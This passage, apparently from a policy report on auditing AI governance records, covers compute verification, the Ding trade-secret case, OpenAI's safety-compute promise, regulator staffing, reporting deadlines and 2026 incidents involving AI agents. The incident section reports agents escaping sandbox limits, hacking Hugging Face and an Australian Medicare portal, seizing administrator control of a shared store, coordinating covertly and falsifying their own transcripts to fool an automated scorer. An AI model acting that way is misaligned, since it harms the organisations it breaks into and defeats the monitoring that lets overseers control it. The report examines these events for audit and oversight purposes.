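| Re-running training | That the declared work produced the declared model | Data, code and weights, unless a trusted cluster hides them | Needs research |
| Protected mode on AI chips | Which software ran | Little, if it works | Needs research |
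| FlexHEG | Total compute, and many other claims | Little, if it works | Needs research |

The mechanisms that reveal most about a training run are the least mature. The rating for re-running may be slightly out of date, since Liu and Sharma published a working prototype five months later, although on models far smaller than those any law targets. Baker and colleagues similarly expect technical checks on the hardware to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, but they think programmes that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection, could start with little preparation.

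Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future. They agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but argue that physical access to data centres can often replace it. Inspectors can count chips by hand and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This is harder politically, but it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

### Objections

**Undeclared chips.** Checks on declared data centres can't detect forbidden work done elsewhere, and a hidden site needn't be enormous. Under the same assumptions as before, 5,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The servers that American prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 were worth at least $510 million. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 (an assumed figure), that is about 12,750 chips, enough to reach the threshold in about 23 days.

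The usual proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking because a search could miss a well-hidden site, and because several small sites may be able to train one model together. Tracking works for chips made after a registry begins, as long as a few companies make nearly all of them. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, especially as China builds its own chip industry.

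**Hardware tampering.** A state that owns a chip can take it to a laboratory, and no known design would withstand an attacker with unlimited time and money. Attacks such as TEE.fail, described earlier, already extract keys from commercial equipment. Ansari answers that attacks on individual chips don't scale easily, since a cheating state would have to alter thousands, and that the sensible aim is to make tampering leave traces. If 5% of 100,000 chips show signs of tampering, an inspector who examines 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This argument fails if someone compromises the design or the factory, because every chip would then have the same fault and none would look unusual. Baker and colleagues list how to compare a finished chip with its published design among their unsolved problems.

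**Confidentiality.** Developers fear that a verification system could give rivals or foreign governments access to their models. Sealed devices and trusted clusters are meant to release only a few bits, such as pass or fail, and the developer can inspect the program that controls this output. Auditors worry that a developer who knows the test in detail may learn how to pass it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the test questions secret while publishing strict limits on what the test can report. Until somebody builds and attacks such a system, a developer has good reason to be cautious about handing over its weights.

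**Chips already in use.** Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find some of them. Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but this takes a long time. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the full set of on-chip features would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the chips in use had them. If work had begun in earnest when Ansari was writing, enough chips would have the features some time between late 2031 and 2034.

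Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing machines. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research. Until such devices are ready, a regulator that wants to check a compute figure would have to combine billing records, site visits and, with the developer's cooperation, a re-run of some segments of the computation.

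## Records of people: access lists, safety teams and regulators' staff

Sealed chips do little to stop an employee with a valid login from copying a model's weights. Auditors therefore need records of people as well as machines, showing who can access the weights, whether people lost access when they left, who is responsible for a safety decision, and how many people do the work. Most of this information is in administrative data such as staff lists, door logs and budgets.

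### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to authorise access to unreleased weights only for people and software that need it, to require more than a password, and to review the authorisations at least every six months. They also agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who have such access or might reasonably obtain it.

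Under the same chapter, signatories make senior managers responsible for managing systemic risk and assign someone else to oversee them. Top management must make sure these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for any of these, so an auditor would have to judge what is appropriate.

More general security standards cover departures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*. Its controls require an organisation to review accounts regularly and tell account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs. When someone leaves, the organisation must also disable their access within a set time, cancel their credentials, hold an exit interview and recover its property. Each organisation chooses its own time limits, so one that closes accounts within an hour of a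 departure and one that takes a month can both comply.

Access lists go out of date like other records. Suppose 200 people are authorised to access a model's weights, and each year 15% of them leave or move to work that doesn't need the access. If nobody removes them until the six-monthly review, the ageing formula from the first section implies about seven outdated authorisations on average, and about 14 just before each review. If a company removes access on the day someone leaves, it needs the review mainly to catch people who moved to other work within the company.

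Neither control covers a current employee who needs the access and misuses it.

### The Ding case at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, a job that entitled him to see confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

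Google's staff records also omitted Ding's other jobs. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in April 2023 told investors that he held it. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded and was running his own company, Zhisuan. Both roles began after 2019, so a background check that year could not have found them. His contract barred outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but prosecutors say he told Google about neither role.

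In December 2023 several of Google's records were wrong at once.

| Date | What Google had on record | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 and 8 December | Ding's badge was scanned at his US office | He was in China, and another employee scanned the badge |
| 8 December | His signed statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's information | The files from 2022 and 2023 were still in his account |
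| 26 December | His resignation, with a last day of 5 January | He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |

Google had asked for the signed statement because it noticed a new upload that Ding made from China on 2 December. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. On 29 December Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Investigators then watched video from the building's entrance and saw the other employee scanning Ding's badge. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the employee as one of Ding's former interns.

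An access audit based on the badge data would have placed Ding in his US office on all three days, because a badge reader records which badge opened a door, not who carried it. Checking a random sample of entries against camera footage would probably not have helped. If an office logs 10,000 entries in a month and three are false, an auditor who checks 60 entries at random has about a 1.8% chance of picking a false one.

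Google's software raised an "Impossible Location Signal" for the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the same person's account logged in from an internet address somewhere else. Prosecutors don't state in the indictment whether it raised one in December. A false scan in California should have made an alert more likely if Ding was logging in from China without hiding his location. The software would have raised no signal if he didn't log in on those days, or if he connected through a machine in the United States.

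Google would have passed the other standard tests too. An auditor reviewing access rights would have seen a current employee whose job required them. A check of departures would have shown that Google disabled his account a week before his last day, earlier than the usual rule requires. By then the first files had been outside the company for 19 months.

Google recorded file transfers from its network, so the evidence was in its logs all that time. Nobody had searched the engineer's history, and on 8 December the company accepted his signed statement about it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement. A search of his history on 8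 December might have prevented the download. For an auditor, the more useful question would have been how Google followed up an alert about someone with this much access.

At the trial, the two sides gave different accounts of who else could open the files. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. They argued that Google had therefore not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, as the legal definition of a trade secret requires. Both accounts of access could be accurate, since prosecutors were describing the trade secrets and Ding's lawyers were describing many of the documents. A dated list of permissions for each file would show how far the accounts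 conflict. The jury evidently accepted that Google's measures were reasonable.

### The charges and the rulings

The charges against Ding grew as investigators learned more. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), a grand jury charged him with four counts of theft of trade secrets and put the number of files at more than 500. Eleven months later, the superseding indictment charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and cited more than 1,000 files. At trial, the government described 105 documents as trade secrets. An auditor relying on the first indictment in 2024 would have reported about half as many files as the second one did.

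A San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria denied him an acquittal or a new trial but postponed deciding whether he had intended to benefit the Chinese government, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. On 20 August, Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage, unlike theft, requires a link to a foreign state.

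The dates seem to have mattered here. In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The presentations in which he cited Chinese government policy, and his application to a state-sponsored talent programme, showed his intentions in November and December 2023, months after the uploads in the case had ended.

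On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Only the court's written judgment can settle which is right. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct.

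### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

Counting the people who work on safety, or the resources they get, is hard because someone has to decide what to include. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

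Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune also reported that it was unclear even within the team how the company would calculate the share or spread it over the four years.

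OpenAI responded that summer, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a group of US senators that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout OpenAI instead of just one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote around the same time that at least 20% of the company's computing resources would go to safety efforts across the company. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because it described Superalignment as the main bet and said that other teams would contribute. But it also tied the 20% to the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. Altman also left out that the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023.

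An invented example shows how much the wording left open to interpretation. A company has secured 100,000 chips for four years, or 400,000 chip-years, 20% of which is 80,000 chip-years. A year later its fleet has doubled to 200,000 chips.

| Reading of the promise | Chips for safety in the first or second year | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the original fleet every year | 20,000 | The new team |
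| 2% of the original fleet for three years and the rest in the fourth | 2,000 | The new team |
| 20% of whatever the company has now | 40,000 | Any team doing safety work |

If the new team received 2,000 chips, its members could fairly complain under the first reading, while the company could claim under the second that it was on schedule. Under the third, the team's share alone wouldn't show whether the company had met its commitment, because chips that other groups used for safety tests would also count.

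Four facts would have settled the dispute: how much compute OpenAI had secured on the day of the announcement, the planned schedule, the chip-hours each project used every month, and the rule for calling a project safety work. If OpenAI had published the first two in July 2023, it would have removed most of the ambiguity before the dispute began. Any company that divides chips among its teams has the monthly figures in some form, because software assigns the jobs. An auditor could have compared the totals with bills from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing at the time. The bills wouldn't have shown which jobs were for safety, so the auditor would also have had to inspect a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work.

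Headcounts of safety staff are also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. He knew the group, but this was one former employee's estimate, and it depended on whose work he counted as part of the subject. OpenAI defended its safety record in reply but did not publish its own count. A list of teams wouldn't have settled the number either, because some members of the Superalignment team kept working on the same problems elsewhere in the company after it was disbanded in May 2024.

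Developers now publish more about their safety procedures than about the people who carry them out. Anthropic's scaling policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's framework has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leaders. These documents help an auditor find out who is answerable, but they don't normally include a dated count of safety staff or the share of compute that safety work received. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. By those figures, the team had nearly doubled, but without a starting number an outsider can't tell whether it grew from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190. The European code may eventually help, since the AI Office can ask signatories how they allocated staff and compute, but the answers need not become public.

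### The staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security

Regulators' staff records are more open than companies', but they can still be misleading. The export bureau that left 99 of its inspections open in its database has long said that it is short of staff. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign risks in communications technology, which is separate from export controls. Export Administration, the part of the bureau that writes the rules and reviews licence applications, went from 217 positions to 218, while the bureau's workload grew.

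GAO also found that the bureau had made no long-term plan for its whole workforce since 2016. That plan was supposed to guide budgets through fiscal year 2022, but it stopped appearing in budget requests after 2017. Officials couldn't confirm whether anyone had used it later, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In that situation an auditor has only documents to rely on, and these didn't show whether the plan was used either. GAO recommended a new long-term plan, and the Commerce Department agreed.

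GAO published its report on 26 June 2025, nearly nine months after the last day it covered, and President Trump took office in between. In spring 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article TTNews carried as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, based on federal workforce statistics from the Office of Personnel Management.

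At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant, so the bureau had about 533 people. A loss of 101 people, or 19%, implies a starting headcount between 518 and 546, which is consistent with that total. The match is good evidence that GAO's figure was right for its date, although the personnel office gets its data from the agencies, so the two sources are not fully independent.

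| Measure | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions | 585 | End of fiscal year 2024 |
| People in those positions | About 533 | End of fiscal year 2024 |
| People after the reported losses | About 432 | Spring 2026 |

Someone who took 585 from GAO's summary as the size of the bureau in spring 2026 would have overstated it by about 35%. Some of that error comes from counting vacant positions as staff, which a careful reader could correct. The rest comes from departures that a report on the years to 2024 could not have included. GAO had stated the years it covered, and its main recommendation became more urgent as people left. But an official who cited the report in 2026 as evidence that the bureau was growing would have been wrong.

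That official couldn't have foreseen these departures using the ageing formula, because it assumes a steady rate of change and the departures followed a change of government. Someone who projected the growth from 2013 to 2024 forward would have got even the direction of change wrong.

Bloomberg also estimated departures within Export Administration, for which it had no official figure. Its reporters compared LinkedIn profiles with the agency's website, interviewed people who knew of the changes, and concluded that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left. This method can miss departures because people often update their profiles late, and it can overstate the net loss of staff because it leaves out new hires. The 218 came from a budget request and matches GAO's count of funded positions, so the unit probably had fewer employees than that, and the share who left was probably higher.

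Which staff left may matter more than how many. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. The director responsible for semiconductor licences had left, and some of the article's sources said at least 15 licensing officers had too. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they worked. That person also blamed the fall in processed licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications, so the departures can't explain all of it.

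The bureau planned to add 100 staff by July 2026. If it managed that without further losses, it would have had about 532 people, one fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. But most of the new money was for enforcement, while many of the departures were among the people who write rules and decide licences, and nine of the senior officials who left had each worked there for a decade or more. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed these changes.

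In a letter of 29 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to say by 12 August how many employees had left the bureau since 20 January 2025 and how many it had replaced. The letter also gives a figure of roughly 20%, which covers the whole department and is easy to confuse with the bureau's own 19%. To compare the bureau as it is now with the one GAO audited, an outsider would need dated figures for filled positions, arrivals and departures in each office.

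## Activity logs and late reports in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Staff lists and access lists show who could have done something, but an auditor needs activity logs to find out what an AI agent did. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As it works, the software around it saves a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, each command it issues and the output. A good transcript also gives the time of each step, the exact version of the model and the active safeguards. The server of a website that the agent visits may also keep its own record of the visit.

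An activity log is a more detailed deployment record than an inventory. In the incidents of 2026 it was often the only such record, because the developers were testing or training the agents involved, and no register of systems in use would have listed them.

Software writes each line of a log as the event happens, so record lag is close to zero and entries don't become stale. But parts of a log can go missing, an agent can alter it, or nobody may read it, as happened with Google's records of Ding's uploads. Any delay is usually in the report that somebody writes from the log.

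### Four dates for each incident

| Incident (2026) | Event | Developer learned of it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By 24 September |
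| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Not established | Not established | September |

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it and looked for information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

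Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. Each company could therefore verify part of the other's account. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July and later added two dated updates to the same page, so readers can see when the account changed.

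The date of discovery is harder to determine than the table suggests. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance at the time.

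The early warnings show that a company can have a fact in its logs, and even in its responders' notes, weeks before anyone with authority knows it. They don't change the discovery date for the July intrusion, which hadn't happened yet. The date of the event is also debatable. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May, and others did so on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

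In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the access. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an agent on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face breach, and emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find the access in its own logs and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell anyone.

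Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They wrote to a generic inbox. The public learned of the breach about two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

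For Anthropic and Google, only the dates of the incidents and their disclosure are clear. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, three to four months after the earliest break-in. Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a Gemini test in May, three to five months earlier. Without knowing when each company noticed the problem, outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to detect it or slow to disclose it, and the two failures have different remedies.

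Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face breach and found no case like OpenAI's in Australia. That is useful evidence, but to judge it, an outsider would still need to know how much of the agents' activity those transcripts cover and how often the search misses a breach.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face logs

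The most detailed audit of agent logs so far came from two research organisations, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work inside OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models.

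OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, which is when nearly all the data came from. The review did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems (which lasted until 19 July), or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. It is therefore evidence of how the agents behaved in one week, but not of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

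OpenAI supplied a copy of the agents' message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The reviewers could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

The review changed a great deal as transcripts arrived in stages. On the first visit the reviewers started with about 80 transcripts and received 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the second visit the reviewers estimated that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the calculation and got roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts using a simple search for every agent that had touched the message board, similar to a search the reviewers had proposed. The reviewers learned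 only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

By the formula for partial registers in the first section, this difference in coverage greatly changes the range of possible rates. Suppose 7% of the transcripts in a set contain falsified entries. If the set covers 30% of the relevant transcripts, the rate among all of them could be from 2% to 72%. If it covers 90%, the range is 6% to 16%.

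The reviewers also tested the last set for omissions by starting from a different source, as the PCAOB's sampling standard recommends. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more, and could not trace one. They conclude that agents in the set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, though based on the sample alone, the true share could plausibly be as low as 95%. They estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of activity, because many have gaps where a computer had reset.

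The test is also limited because both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, and several findings depend on what OpenAI selected or vouched for.

| Finding | How it depends on OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI copied one storage area, which it estimates held at least 95% of the messages sent through that software. The reviewers did not check this estimate carefully |
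| About 700 agents joined the attack | The transcripts came from OpenAI's search for agents that had used the board, so an agent that worked alone would not appear |
| About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | The final search returned transcripts from those two models only |
| The reviewers missed no critical step between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's assurance. The reviewers saw one transcript from before 6 July |
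| The transcripts were complete and unredacted when they arrived | OpenAI's assurance, though the reviewers saw no sign of redaction |

The agents falsified entries in the records of their own activity, a problem that ordinary audits rarely face. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained command results that didn't match what had run. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer they believed would mark their work, and seemed to give little thought to human readers. The reviewers warn that they might have missed more skilful falsifications, and that their automated search missed at least one case they already knew about.

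OpenAI reports that no falsification attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but Wijk and colleagues believed that they had the real transcripts. An auditor would need to know which copy is the original and whether an agent could access it. The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the store to edit or delete messages. The reviewers think significant editing was unlikely but can't rule it out.

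The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual steps. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the step times with the time and computing power available, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them again, the median error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 steps as a check. The order of events in the report is probably right for most purposes, but settling a dispute about who knew what at a particular minute would require the original times.

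Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The reviewers state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. A reader commenting on the copy posted to the discussion site LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed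 OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

METR wants a broader investigation than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks outsiders should also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. It concedes that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower review can give the public basic facts sooner.

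### When the legal clock starts

Three sets of rules impose deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They have two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, ten after a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

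The table applies the main deadlines to OpenAI's two incidents, as a comparison only.

| Rule | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline for Hugging Face | Deadline for Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 25 July | Between 6 August and 5 September |
| SB 53, 15 days | discovers the incident | 4 August | Between 16 August and 15 September |
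| RAISE Act, 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | 23 July | Between 4 August and 3 September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, well within every reporting deadline. Its email about Medicare, on 10 September, would have missed the European and New York deadlines no matter which day in August OpenAI learned of the access. The email would have met California's deadline if OpenAI learned of the access on 26 August or later.

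These deadlines are for reports to regulators. None of the three rules requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, so a company could comply with all of them without telling Services Australia. Kwon's reason for waiting, that OpenAI wanted more facts, is also weak under the European code, which expects the first report to be incomplete. Signatories update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

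Many incidents would fall outside the rules. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads non-sensitive health statistics would meet none of these criteria. The Hugging Face agents come closer to meeting them, since they falsified transcripts in a test designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But this counts only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that. It is also doubtful whether the European code covers a research model that OpenAI never put on the market, though GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale.

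All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer knows something, not from the event itself. Nobody can report an incident they haven't found, but this also gives a company with poor logs more time. Suppose two developers' agents each break into a hospital's website on 1 March. Developer A monitors its agents continuously, finds the break-in on 2 March and reports it on 20 March. Developer B reviews its transcripts once a year, finds the break-in on 1 December and reports it on 10 December. Under a 15-day rule, A has broken the law because it reported 18 days after discovery, while B has complied because it took nine. Yet A reported 19 days after the event and B 284. A third developer that keeps no transcripts, and so never discovers its break-in, never owes a report.

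Counting the deadline from the event would reverse these results but cause another problem. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by 3 July, about a month before it knew. A developer that finds an old break-in would already have missed the deadline, and might decide it is safer not to report it. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching old logs, and this rule would give developers a reason not to do so.

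A reporting deadline that runs from discovery probably works better if the law also requires developers to keep logs and review them at set intervals, so that failing to look is itself a breach. Alternatively, the clock could start when the developer ought to have known. New York's legislators moved slightly in that direction with the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025, which also counted from the moment a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under that test, a lawyer would ask whether what an on-call engineer knew on a given night counts as the company's knowledge, and OpenAI's responders' notes from 27 June show how much could depend on the answer.

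Australia has no such deadline for AI incidents yet. Its government is considering a mandatory reporting regime, and OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would welcome one.

### Changes to monitoring and retention

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work and much less in research tests. It now aims to monitor every task where a model has access to tools. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test, which addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than better software would.

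OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this claim because planned fixes were outside their scope. Some evidence from practice comes from Kwon, who told the hearing that the company now monitors training models in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. He also said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information.

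OpenAI is also reviewing records going back to November 2025, and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is roughly $3 per chip-hour, close to ordinary rental prices, so the chip and cost figures are at least consistent with each other. The number of organisations may grow as the review continues, and Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would adjust its approach if it found more Australian cases.

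OpenAI's technical report doesn't specify how long the company will keep its logs. When a first search misses an incident, keeping the logs matters as much as monitoring. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the record of the Medicare access would have been gone by 18 July, at least two weeks before anyone looked for it. Under the EU code, signatories should keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this applies to incidents a company has already identified, not to the raw transcripts in which it might find others.

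## Audits required by law: hiring tools in New York City and frontier developers in the states

Some American laws require routine audits by an outside examiner, even if nobody has complained. New York City has the longest experience with them. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Three states have since passed laws on frontier developers, and one, Illinois, will require audits starting in 2028.

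### How a bias audit works

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

Most of the audit is arithmetic on past results. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied, which gives that group's selection rate, and then compares it with the rate of the group selected most often:

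impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

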